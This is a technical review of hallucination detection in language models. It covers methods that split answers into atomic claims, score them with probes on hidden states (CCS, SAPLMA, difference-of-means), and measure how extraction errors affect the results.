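# Checking Facts Extracted from Language Model Text with Probes on Internal States

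## What is extracted, and what a probe reads

Large language models write fluent text that mixes true and false statements. Researchers usually call the false ones hallucinations. One way to find them is to split the text into separate statements and score each with a probe, a small classifier trained on the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes text. Training the probe does not change the language model. No standard system does all of this, and many studies cover only part of the process.

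Suppose a language model writes, "The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris and opened to the public in 1899." The place is right, but the tower opened in 1889. A single verdict on the whole sentence would either accept the wrong date or reject the correct place. A checking system therefore begins by extracting the claims, usually by prompting a language model to rewrite the answer as short sentences that each state one fact: "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899." It then runs each claim through a language model and saves some of the model's internal numbers, called hidden states. The probe turns those numbers into a score between 0 and 1, which the system compares with a threshold. If the first claim scored 0.77 and the second 0.31 (invented figures), the system would accept the place and flag the date at a threshold of 0.5, but send both claims to a person at a threshold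 of 0.8.

Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, built something close to this whole chain. Their program also maps each score back to the words that made the claim, so readers see the original answer shaded from red to green. In their example, a model has written a biography of the linguist Alexander Vovin, and the probe gives a score of 0.48 to the false claim that he was a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The program would catch this claim with a threshold of 0.5 but miss it with a threshold of 0.45.

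### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Software splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, before a language model processes it. In Llama 3, a family of models from Meta that many probing studies use, a token covers 3.94 characters of English on average, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). At that rate, the 32-character sentence "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899." is about eight tokens.

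The model looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each token and then revises it in a series of layers. According to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), the vector after a layer equals the vector before it plus the outputs of an attention step and a feed-forward step. The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward step works on each token's vector separately. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector at that point. To generate text, the model converts the final token's vector after the last layer into a probability for every possible next token.

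The version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, and the largest version has 126 layers and 16,384 numbers. Eight tokens in the smaller model produce 256 hidden states, or about a million numbers, so the designer of a probe has to choose which hidden states to use. The last token is a natural choice. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole claim. Han and colleagues compared the first, second-last and last tokens and found that the last worked best.

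The choice of layer is less settled. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried every layer from the tenth upwards in three small models and got the best results about halfway up. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, attached their probe 95% of the way up by default (layer 76 of 80 in a 70-billion-parameter model). The two groups used different models, texts and labels, so their results do not show which depth is better in general.

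### The linear probe

Probing is older than the current interest in hallucinations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and other linguistic properties. Fact-checking probes keep the method and change the property. The simplest kind is linear:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

h is the hidden state, and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The product w·h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant added to that sum. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), maps any total to a number between 0 and 1, and maps 0 to 0.5. If w·h + b = 1.2, then e^(−1.2) is about 0.30 and p is 1/1.30, or about 0.77, the score of the Paris claim above. A total of −0.8 gives 0.31, the score of the date. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe consists of 4,096 weights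 and one constant.

Training finds the values of w and b from a set of claims labeled 1 for true and 0 for false, together with the hidden state for each claim. The training program scores every claim and computes a penalty, the logistic loss, that grows steeply when the probe is confident and wrong. At a score of 0.77, the penalty is 0.26 for a true claim and 1.47 for a false one. The program then adjusts the weights to reduce the total penalty, and repeats. Han and colleagues add a second penalty on the weights, which pushes most of them to zero, so the probe relies on a small part of the hidden state. The meaning of a high score depends on the labels. Obeso and colleagues use the same formula but label fabricated names and dates 1, so a high score in their system indicates a likely fabrication.

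Some probes are small neural networks or sets of decision trees rather than linear models. Belinkov describes the usual objection that a more flexible probe can memorize surface patterns in its training data, in which case its accuracy is little evidence about the language model. This matters most to researchers who want to learn how a model works. Someone who only wants to catch errors can accept a flexible probe if it keeps working on new data. Bhandari and colleagues found that a small network beat the best linear probe by 0.05 to 0.10 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It also did better in five of six tests on datasets not used in its training. Han and colleagues, working with longer texts, got only a marginal gain from decision trees. Linear probes are therefore a reasonable starting point, but not always the best detectors.

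### Where the systems differ

Besides choosing a formula and a training method, a designer has to decide what counts as one item to check, which text the probe reads, which model processes that text, and where the labels come from. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) scores claims from any source, including people. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) also scores claims, but its classifier reads the model's attention weights and output probabilities rather than its hidden states, so it is similar to a probe but not strictly one. *FLAME* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2024) scores entries in knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. *VERDICT* (P M, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) scores values that a model has copied out of business documents.

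| System | Unit | Text read | Model read | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Atomic claim | Restated claim | The generator or a smaller model | Search of Wikipedia or the web |
| Obeso and colleagues | Entity | Original tokens | Usually the generator | A language model with web search |
| Shelmanov and colleagues | Atomic claim | Original tokens | The generator | Judgements by GPT-4o |
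| Vazhentsev and colleagues | Atomic claim | The claim alone | Any open model | Existing datasets and model judgements |
| Xue and colleagues | Triple | A question about the triple | A separate open model | Knowledge graph entries and corrupted copies |
| P M and colleagues | Field | The second model's output about the field | A second open model | Annotated documents |

An atomic claim is a short, self-contained sentence that states one checkable fact. Atomic claims can express almost anything, but a system has to wait for the model to finish a sentence before extracting one, and the extraction can distort what the answer said. Obeso and colleagues chose entities (names, dates, citations) because an entity occupies definite tokens and a probe can flag it while the model is still writing. They argue that false claims usually contain a fabricated or misused entity. There are exceptions, such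 as "Paris lies north of London", which is false even though both cities are real.

A triple reduces a fact to subject, relation and object, as in (Eiffel Tower, opened in, 1899). Triples are easy to compare with a database, but they can lose qualifications. For example, *FLEEK* (2023), a fact-checking system built on triples, includes (Taylor Swift; age; 30 years old), which was true for only one year. A field is a named slot in a form, such as "invoice date", together with the value a system has filled in.

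The choice of text matters because a hidden state depends on everything that came before it. A restated claim is given to the model as a clean new sentence. Han and colleagues think their simple probes work partly because this uniform format removes differences in style. However, the new sentence lacks the context in which the model first made the claim. Reading in place keeps that context but requires working out which tokens belong to which claim. Other designs fall in between. Xue and colleagues put each triple into a question beginning "Is this true" and read the hidden state at the last token. Bhandari and colleagues add the word "True" or "False" after an answer and train the probe to detect whether the added word fits. They use equal numbers of all four combinations of correct or incorrect answer and added word, so the probe can't rely on the answer's length or style.

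Access often determines which model a probe reads. Companies that offer their models only through an online interface generally do not expose hidden states, so a checker needs a second model with open weights. P M and colleagues use Google's Gemini 3 Flash to extract values from a document. A small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, then writes the coordinates of each value on the page, and their classifier reads the small model's hidden states at the coordinate tokens. Those hidden states contain only what the second model itself encodes, so they will not reflect the generator's uncertainty about a date, for example, unless the text does.

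The probe learns to reproduce its training labels, including their mistakes. Han and colleagues take the verdicts of their search-based verifier as correct. Bhandari and colleagues compare each answer with a reference answer by approximate string matching, which marks a request for clarification as an error. A good test result therefore shows primarily that the probe's outputs match the labels.

### False, unsupported and dishonest

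Labellers differ in what they count as a bad claim. A claim is false if it does not fit the facts, and unsupported if a given document does not back it up. An unsupported claim may well be true, since a brochure about the Eiffel Tower's ironwork need not mention that the tower is in Paris. A brochure with a misprint may also support a false claim, such as the date 1899 instead of 1889. Vazhentsev and colleagues separate factual correctness from faithfulness to a retrieved text, and they target correctness. P M and colleagues count a value as right if it matches what annotators recorded from the document, even if the document is wrong. Obeso and colleagues mix the two standards to some extent, because they counted a claim as a hallucination when their labelling model answered "Insufficient Information". Their probe may therefore learn to flag some facts that are true but obscure.

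In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. They treat a model's consistent answers to neutral questions as its belief. By this definition, a model is lying if it answers 1889 when asked neutrally but 1899 under pressure to mislead. If it answers 1899 both times, it is mistaken. Labels for factual accuracy mark 1899 as false in both cases, so they don't directly teach a probe to distinguish belief from truth.

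### Other ways to check a claim

Retrieval-based verifiers search documents or the web for support, which gives them access to facts the model never learned. Han and colleagues measured a cost of about $6.60 per 1,000 claims for web-based checks, whereas a probe needs only a single pass through a model. Repeated sampling asks the model the same question several times and looks for disagreement. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) draws ten answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread. Other checks take less computation. Some use the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, though these also fall when the uncertainty is only about phrasing. Others ask a model directly whether the claim is true.

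Each of these methods can miss errors. Chauhan (2026) points out in *DECK* that a model that has absorbed a common misconception will repeat it every time and with high probability, so neither sampling nor output probabilities will reveal the error. A separate model acting as judge may catch it, provided that model did not learn the same misconception. Probes are not guaranteed to catch such errors either. Chauhan tested one on unanswerable questions that Llama-3-8B tended to answer confidently and consistently. The probe did no better than chance at the last layer, and there was only a weak signal at a middle layer.

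Comparisons between probes and sampling methods also need some care, because many benchmarks supply an answer with each question. As Aiersilan (2026) notes in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, a probe then reads the supplied answer, while a sampling method generates new ones from the question alone. The probe's score therefore applies to one particular answer, and the sampling method's score measures how much the model's own answers vary.

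### How to read the results

Most studies report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case (here, a true claim) scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it.

A probe's scores are calibrated if they match frequencies, so that about 80% of the claims scored 0.8 are true. Users need calibration to treat a score as a probability, and it depends heavily on the base rate, the share of claims that are true. In the biographies that Han and colleagues tested, about 34% of the claims from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model were true, against 71% for the 70-billion-parameter version. A checker that called every claim true would be right 71% of the time on the larger model's text, but its AUROC would be 0.5. Aiersilan's test sets are almost exactly half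 true and half false, and scores fitted to that balance may be off when the share of true claims changes.

Coverage is the share of claims that a system accepts without review at a given threshold. It should be reported with precision, the share of those accepted claims that are correct. P M and colleagues found a case where the other measures mislead. On one set of forms, their small model, before any extra training, marked the correct place on the page for only about 2% of the fields. The classifier that judged these locations had an AUROC of 0.980, and its scores differed from the observed frequencies by an average of only 0.006. It gave nearly every field a very low score, which was accurate because nearly every location was wrong. But the system accepted only 1% of the fields, so a person would still have had to check the other 99%.

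## Turning an answer into separate checkable claims

A probe scores only the claims that an extractor passes to it, so any claim the extractor drops goes unchecked. If the extractor changes a claim, the score applies to the changed version.

Much current work on extraction builds on FActScore, a measure of factual accuracy for long answers. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, collected biographies written by language models, used a model to draft a list of atomic claims (which they call atomic facts), and had people revise the drafts and check them against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. The score of an answer is a simple fraction:

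FActScore = facts that the source supports / facts extracted

ChatGPT's average FActScore was 58.3%. SAFE (2024) adds instructions to FActScore's extraction prompt and uses a second prompt to make each fact understandable on its own. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) compares SAFE and several other extractors with Claimify, a system that Metropolitansky and Larson built at Microsoft Research.

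### One sentence in two formats

Take the sentence "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, shared the 1903 physics prize with her husband." An extractor could write it as atomic claims or as triples:

| Atomic claim | Triple |
|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw) |
| Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. | (Marie Curie, won, Nobel Prize in Physics) |
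| Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband. | (Marie Curie, shared a prize with, Pierre Curie) |

The words "Nobel" and "Pierre" are not in the original. Both additions are correct, but the extractor had to get them from elsewhere in the answer or from the language model's knowledge, which could be wrong.

The second triple has no slot for the year. If the answer had said 1905, this triple would still be true, and no probe would score the error. The third triple doesn't identify the prize, and Curie won another one, for chemistry, in 1911. One remedy is to treat "1903 Nobel Prize in Physics" as a single object. Another is to treat the award as an event with its own triples for the year and each winner. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea from the philosophy of language to break a sentence into properties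 of single things or events and relations between two of them.

Henri Becquerel received half of the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics, and the Curies shared the other half. The original sentence leaves him out but doesn't rule out that he won. An extractor that wrote "Marie and Pierre Curie were the only winners" would turn a true sentence into a false claim. If the answer did name Becquerel, triples would have to split the three-way award into pairs, losing how the prize was divided.

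Hedges are also difficult to turn into claims. If the answer had said that Curie "may have been born in Kraków", the triple (Marie Curie, born in, Kraków) would omit the doubt and be false. An atomic claim can keep "may have", but then it is hard to say what evidence would make it false. Forms with fixed fields avoid some of these choices because someone has already decided which values to extract.

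### How Claimify works

Claimify takes a question and its answer as input, splits the answer into sentences, and attaches some of the surrounding text to each sentence as context. A language model then processes each sentence in three stages.

Claimify's selection stage removes content that nobody could verify. Microsoft's blog post *Claimify* gives the example of a sentence saying that a partnership between John and Jane "illustrates the importance of collaboration". Only the existence of the partnership is verifiable, so the model rewrites the sentence to keep only that part. If a sentence contains nothing verifiable, Claimify extracts no claims from it.

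Claimify's disambiguation stage looks for words with an unclear reference, such as "next year", and for grammar that allows several readings. For example, a sentence that credits AI with advances in renewable energy and sustainable agriculture "at Company A and Company B" could mean both advances at both companies, or one at each. The model assesses whether a group of readers would probably agree on one reading, given the question and context. Readers might agree if the context showed that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use. If readers probably would not agree, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts.

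The decomposition stage splits what is left into standalone claims. It puts inferred words in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so readers can see which parts were not in the original sentence.

This caution can discard checkable claims along with ambiguous ones, as in Microsoft's own example, an answer about problems in emerging markets. One sentence reported a U.N. finding that contaminated water had made residents of Derna, Libya, ill, "highlighting the need for improved water management". Claimify could not determine whether the U.N. or the writer had drawn that conclusion, so it discarded the whole sentence, including the checkable claim that the U.N. had linked the water to illness. In the main experiments, Claimify discarded between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences for ambiguity, depending on the language model.

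Claimify did worse on another sentence, which said that countries like Afghanistan and Sudan had faced challenges similar to Libya's. It produced six claims, including one that Afghanistan had experienced challenges related to contaminated water. The answer did not say that, and similar challenges need not include every problem that Libya had.

### What makes a good extraction

Metropolitansky and Larson judge extractors by three criteria, two of which are entailment and coverage. Entailment means that the claims must be true if the source text is true. Coverage means that the claims include the verifiable information and leave out the rest. To measure coverage, a language model breaks each sentence into elements and checks which of them appear in the claims. For example, "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" has two verifiable elements, the number of stars and the number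 of stripes, and one opinion, that the flag is iconic. An extractor that returned only "The American flag is iconic" would miss both verifiable elements and wrongly include the opinion.

The third criterion, decontextualization, checks whether a claim is missing context it needs. A model writes a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, and a search system looks for evidence on both versions. Broadly, the original claim fails if the extra context would have changed the verdict, or if the evidence found for the original is about something else. For example, "Miller has been described as an architect" could find support in a page about a designer of buildings, when the source meant the architect of an immigration policy.

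This test suits systems that search for evidence, but it works less well for probes. Extra words change a claim's hidden states even when they wouldn't change a search result, so a claim could pass the test and still get a different probe score once the context is restored.

Metropolitansky and Larson leave out atomicity, the requirement that a claim be as small as possible, because there is no clear point at which to stop splitting. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits into one claim per state, but one could also extract "California exists". Earlier studies had also found that smaller claims do not consistently improve fact-checking.

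They tested the extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. Three annotators labeled 6,490 sentences from these answers and found a factual claim in 63% of the sentences. The table shows the results with GPT-4o as the extractor. VeriScore and DnD are other methods that each use a single prompt to split sentences and add context. The coverage score (macro F1) is higher when an extractor captures verifiable elements and leaves out unverifiable ones.

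| Method | Claims entailed by the source | Coverage score | Claims passing the context test (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 83.7% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 62.5% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 57.3% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 56.2% | 78.4% |

Claimify's clearest advantage is in coverage, and its lead over SAFE comes almost entirely from filtering out opinions. Both methods captured about 87% to 88% of the verifiable elements, but Claimify kept out 89% of the unverifiable ones and SAFE only 26%. SAFE's prompt has no instructions for sentences without factual claims, which probably explains much of the gap. Removing Claimify's selection stage cut its coverage score to 54.4%, while removing disambiguation cut it to 75.9%. VeriScore rarely extracts opinions but missed 44% of the verifiable elements.

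These results come from one dataset, and GPT-4o did most of the grading. Its grading seems sound, since Metropolitansky and Larson labeled 80 claims for entailment themselves and disagreed with GPT-4o on only five.

### Extraction errors and their effect on a probe

Estimates of the error rate depend on what counts as an error. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a check by two of its authors of 410 claims from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the answer, and another 13 (3.2%) needed context to make sense. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a higher error rate, up to 8–12% of claims, based on a manual check of 50 examples. Common errors in that check included claims that contain two assertions. Both samples are small. The studies that describe extraction errors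 mostly used checkers other than probes, so the effects on probes described below are inferences from how probes work.

**Unresolved pronouns.** A language model given only "She was born in Warsaw" cannot identify "she", so a probe on its hidden states can reflect, at best, how plausible Warsaw is as a birthplace. Reading the hidden states in place, within the original answer, keeps the earlier context and avoids this problem.

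This error may be much more common than the 3.2% above suggests. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *JointCQ*, trained a model to write claims and matching search queries together. They adapted Claimify's three criteria to filter the training data, and had a language model judge whether each claim made sense alone. Only 61.8% of the claims passed this test at first, while more than 90% passed each of the others. Training on unfiltered data made the finished system worse at detecting hallucinations. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, name pronouns as the main bottleneck in HallDetect, their system for comparing an answer with a source document. HallDetect reports false contradictions when pronouns are separated from the names they refer to.

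Extracting a claim from an answer can drop its qualifiers. Microsoft gives the example of a sentence saying that the World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers when member countries failed to meet their obligations. Without the condition, the claim looks false. *NSF-SciFy* (2025), which extracts claims from summaries of research grants, lists a related error in which a hedged statement becomes a flat assertion. A probe would then score a stronger claim than the answer made, so a low score could be right for the extracted claim but misleading about the answer.

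A claim that merges two facts, such as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won the 1905 physics prize," brings back the problem that extraction is meant to solve, because a single score covers both a true part and a false one. If a verifier supplies the probe's training labels, it may also label such a claim as true. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a verifier that accepted a three-part claim because the evidence strongly supported two of the parts, and *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the same pattern among its own errors.

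Duplicate claims give the repeated fact extra weight in training and in averages, though they don't affect the score of any single claim. If copies of a fact end up in both the training and test data, the test will overstate how well the probe handles new facts.

A simple extraction prompt can treat opinions as facts. For example, one extracted the claim that targeted interventions are "crucial for sustainable development" from the emerging-markets answer. An ordinary probe can't indicate that a sentence is not a factual claim, so it scores the opinion like any other sentence. Opinions can also distort training, because if a search finds no support for them and labels them as bad claims, the probe may learn to give evaluative language low scores.

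If the extractor omits a claim, the probe never scores it. The omission usually doesn't lower the probe's test results either, because AUROC covers only extracted claims. An extractor that skips difficult sentences can therefore make a probe look better. Limiting the number of claims has a similar effect. HallDetect extracts at most ten claims from an answer, whereas ChatGPT's biographies in the FActScore study contained 34.7 facts on average.

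The extractor, which is itself a language model, can correct an error in the answer without flagging the change. Suppose an answer gives 1905 as the year Curie won the physics prize, and the extractor writes the correct year, 1903. The probe may then give a high score to a true sentence that the answer never contained, and a program that maps scores back to the original text would mark the wrong date as reliable.

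Oukelmoun and colleagues designed HallDetect's extraction prompt to prevent this. It tells the model to take each claim "exactly as it is written in the answer", even if the claim seems implausible, incorrect or contradictory, and forbids outside knowledge, corrections and rephrasing. The researchers did not compare this prompt with an ordinary one, so it is unclear how many corrections it prevents. It may make pronouns harder to resolve, because it requires standalone sentences but discourages changes such as replacing "she" with a name.

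As another safeguard, Wanner and colleagues recommend comparing each claim with its source sentence and discarding it if the sentence doesn't support it. For example, a claim with the date 1903 should be discarded if the sentence gives 1905. In their extraction method, this filter removed an average of 1.2 of the 43.5 claims per biography. The filter can't recover claims that the extractor left out.

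### How much extraction changes the result

The way an extractor splits a sentence can change the FActScore of the same text. Suppose again that an answer gives the right birthplace for Curie but dates her physics prize to 1905. If the extractor writes one claim about the birthplace and one about the 1905 prize, the score is 50%. If it splits the prize claim into three, saying that she won the prize, that she shared it and that she won it in 1905, then three of the four claims are true and the score is 75%.

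Wanner and colleagues measured this effect on biographies from 12 language models. The average FActScore ranged from 24.1% to 35.3% across extraction methods. The lowest score came from a method that builds claims from the grammar of a sentence, which turned a mention of civil rights into the claim "Rights are civil". The other methods ranged only from 33.0% to 35.3%. The methods that produced the fewest and the most claims, 20.2 and 43.5 per biography, both had an average score of 33.0%. So the average is fairly stable across reasonable extractors, even though they produce very different claims for a checker to score.

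Extraction makes a bigger difference to individual verdicts. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) had GPT-4o-mini use web search to judge 184 ChatGPT answers. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported answers and on unsupported ones, was 65.3% when the model judged each answer whole, 57.9% when it judged claims extracted with FActScore's prompt and 67.3% with VeriScore's. When a model corrected the errors in FActScore's claims, balanced accuracy rose to 67.0%, so extraction errors probably caused most of the drop.

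Hu and colleagues explain the mixed results as a trade-off:

change in accuracy = A(short) × (1 − E) − A(long) × (1 − e)

A(short) and A(long) are the verifier's accuracy on short claims and on the whole text. E is the combined error rate from extracting the claims and searching for every one, and e is the error rate of a single search. Suppose, for illustration, that E is 0.15 and e is 0.05. If a weak verifier's accuracy is 0.70 on the whole text and 0.85 on short claims, splitting the text raises overall accuracy by about 0.06. If a strong verifier's accuracy rises only from 0.88 to 0.90, splitting lowers overall accuracy by about 0.07.

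Other results fit this account. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that GPT-4 performed almost the same when checking atomic facts as when checking whole claims, while results for smaller checkers were mixed. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting claims raised F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) by about 0.06 on one dataset when each smaller claim came with its own evidence. It lowered F1 by about 0.07 on another dataset, which had no such evidence.

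A probe does not search when it scores a claim, so part of E disappears, although search errors can still enter through its training labels. Extraction errors remain, and none of these studies measures their effect on a probe. To measure it, researchers would need to change only the extractor, keep the answers, language model and probe design fixed, and count how many errors in the original answers the system finds. Comparing existing systems would not isolate this effect, because they differ in much more than their extractors.

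## Probes trained on ready-made true and false sentences

The probes that score extracted claims developed from research on the simpler task of classifying prewritten, labeled sentences as true or false. A typical sentence is "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba", so there is no claim to extract. In 2022 and 2023, researchers published three probe designs that later studies have reused: Contrast-Consistent Search, which trains without labels; SAPLMA, a small neural network; and the difference-of-means probe, which needs only two averages.

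### Contrast-Consistent Search

People who label training data make mistakes and may be unable to judge the output of more capable models. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore looked for a probe that needs no labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

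CCS starts with a set of yes-no questions and answers each one both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It saves the hidden state of the last token in each version. The most obvious difference between the two hidden states is the word "Yes" or "No" itself. To remove it, CCS subtracts the average of all the "Yes" hidden states from each "Yes" hidden state, and does the same for "No". A linear probe then gives a score to each version, p(yes) and p(no), and training reduces this loss, averaged over all the questions:

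loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The squared bracket penalizes scores that do not add up to 1. A probe could satisfy that condition by scoring everything 0.5, so the "min" term adds a penalty unless one of the two scores is close to 0. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.05, and scores of 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45.

Nothing in this formula refers to truth. CCS can't determine which end of its scale means "true", because swapping the two scores leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues used whichever direction gave the higher accuracy on the test data, so even a useless probe gets at least 50%.

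*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including movie reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. In many of these datasets, a "true" statement correctly describes a text, such as "this review is positive". CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, leaving out one model that had already been trained on most of the datasets. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after an adjustment to make half of them "yes", and a linear probe trained with labels averaged 83.7%. CCS did worse, at 61.7%, on GPT-J, the only one of the six that is decoder-only, like the Llama models.

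Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the hidden states can still contain the right answer when the output is wrong. However, correctly answered questions at the start had a similar effect, so the prompt may have lowered accuracy just by being unusual.

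### SAPLMA

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained their probe on labeled sentences. Their dataset has 6,084 sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For every topic except scientific facts, they filled in sentence templates from tables to make true sentences such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". They made false sentences such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34" by using the value from another row, chosen at random. ChatGPT wrote the scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked them.

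Azaria and Mitchell's probe, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), takes as input the 4,096 numbers in the hidden state of a sentence's last token and passes them through layers of 256, 128 and 64 units to a sigmoid output. They trained it on five topics at a time and tested it on the sixth, so it could not do well just by learning which words go with true sentences about a particular topic, such as cities.

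At the best layer for each model, SAPLMA averaged 71% accuracy on OPT-6.7b and 83% on Llama 2-7b, both of which have about 7 billion parameters. Its accuracy on Llama 2 ranged from 69% for chemical elements to 92% for cities. The same network reached only 54% when given vectors from BERT, an older language model, so simple patterns in the wording probably don't explain the result. OPT-6.7b also scored about 54% when it was shown a few labeled examples and asked whether a sentence was true.

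The probability a model assigns to a sentence is a poor substitute for such a probe. OPT-6.7b gave "Humans don't need water" a probability about 400,000 times higher than "H2O is water, which is essential for humans", a longer sentence. SAPLMA scored the false sentence 0.03 and the true one 0.90. But it was still sensitive to wording. It scored "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" 0.99 and "Kevin Durant is a basketeer", which uses a rare word for the same thing, 0.05.

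Azaria and Mitchell also tested SAPLMA on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written, which is closer to checking extracted claims. Three people labeled the sentences, and 48.6% were true. SAPLMA, trained only on the ready-made sentences, called about 70% of them true and was right on 56% to 64%, depending on the layer. Its AUROC was 0.76 at the best layer, so it ranked the sentences better than the accuracy suggests. When the researchers used 30% of the sentences to choose a new threshold for that layer, the best one was about 0.88, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. A sentence that scored 0.8 would be rejected at that threshold, so the scores were clearly not usable as probabilities. GPT-4, asked directly whether the same sentences were true, was right on 84%.

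SAPLMA remains in use. *LUMOS* (2026), for example, applies it to multiple-choice questions by scoring each option and picking the highest.

### The difference-of-means probe

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used a simpler formula:

w = (average hidden state of true sentences) − (average hidden state of false sentences)

p = sigmoid(w·h)

Here h is the hidden state minus the average over the whole dataset. If hidden states had only two numbers, and the averages were (0.9, 0.2) for true sentences and (0.3, 0.4) for false ones, w would be the difference, (0.6, −0.2). Computing w this way requires no step-by-step training.

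Marks and Tegmark chose this method because linear probes are usually trained to find the boundary that best separates the training examples. If another feature, such as topic, partly overlaps with truth in the hidden states, training may tilt the probe's weights to cancel it out. The tilted weights separate the training data well but no longer point along the direction that represents truth. Marks and Tegmark also describe a version that corrects for overlapping features, for use when the new data resembles the training data.

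They chose which hidden states to read by running an experiment called patching. They gave a model the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true. They then replaced one hidden state at a time with the corresponding one from a run where the city was Toronto, and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" toward "TRUE". The hidden states with a strong effect were at the city's name, at the last word and full stop of the statement, and at the very end of the prompt. Their probes therefore read the hidden state at the full stop, at layer 15 of 40 in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

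"The Geometry of Truth" uses datasets of simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on number comparisons (such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations. This held for all three types of probe tested (difference-of-means, ordinary linear and CCS).

A probe might achieve this by detecting probable text rather than true text. To check, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text without factual claims, in which the last token was either the most likely or the 100th most likely. These probes did well on the Spanish translations, where truth and probability are correlated, but worse than chance on some other datasets. In negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in France", the probable ending makes the sentence false. The probes trained on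 true and false sentences must therefore use something besides probability.

They also tested whether changing a hidden state along w would change the model's answer. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model confidently treats a false translation as true, the difference-of-means direction from city sentences scored 0.77 in the 13-billion-parameter model, and the ordinary linear probe's direction scored 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they scored 0.58 and 0.55. However, an effect on the model's answers is weak evidence that a direction represents truth, because the direction from the probable-text experiment scored 0.70 in the smaller model even though it was a poor detector of truth.

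### Negated sentences

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested whether these probes still work on sentences negated with "not". They rebuilt SAPLMA on a Llama model with 60 layers and got results similar to the original study's. They then negated some of the test sentences, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated sentences were true. They also trained new probes on all the original topics, including the one being tested, plus negated sentences from one other topic.

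| Test topic and layer | Original sentences | Negated sentences | Negated sentences, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, layer 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Facts, layer 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Facts, layer 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| Companies, layer 60 | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |
| Companies, layer 56 | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |
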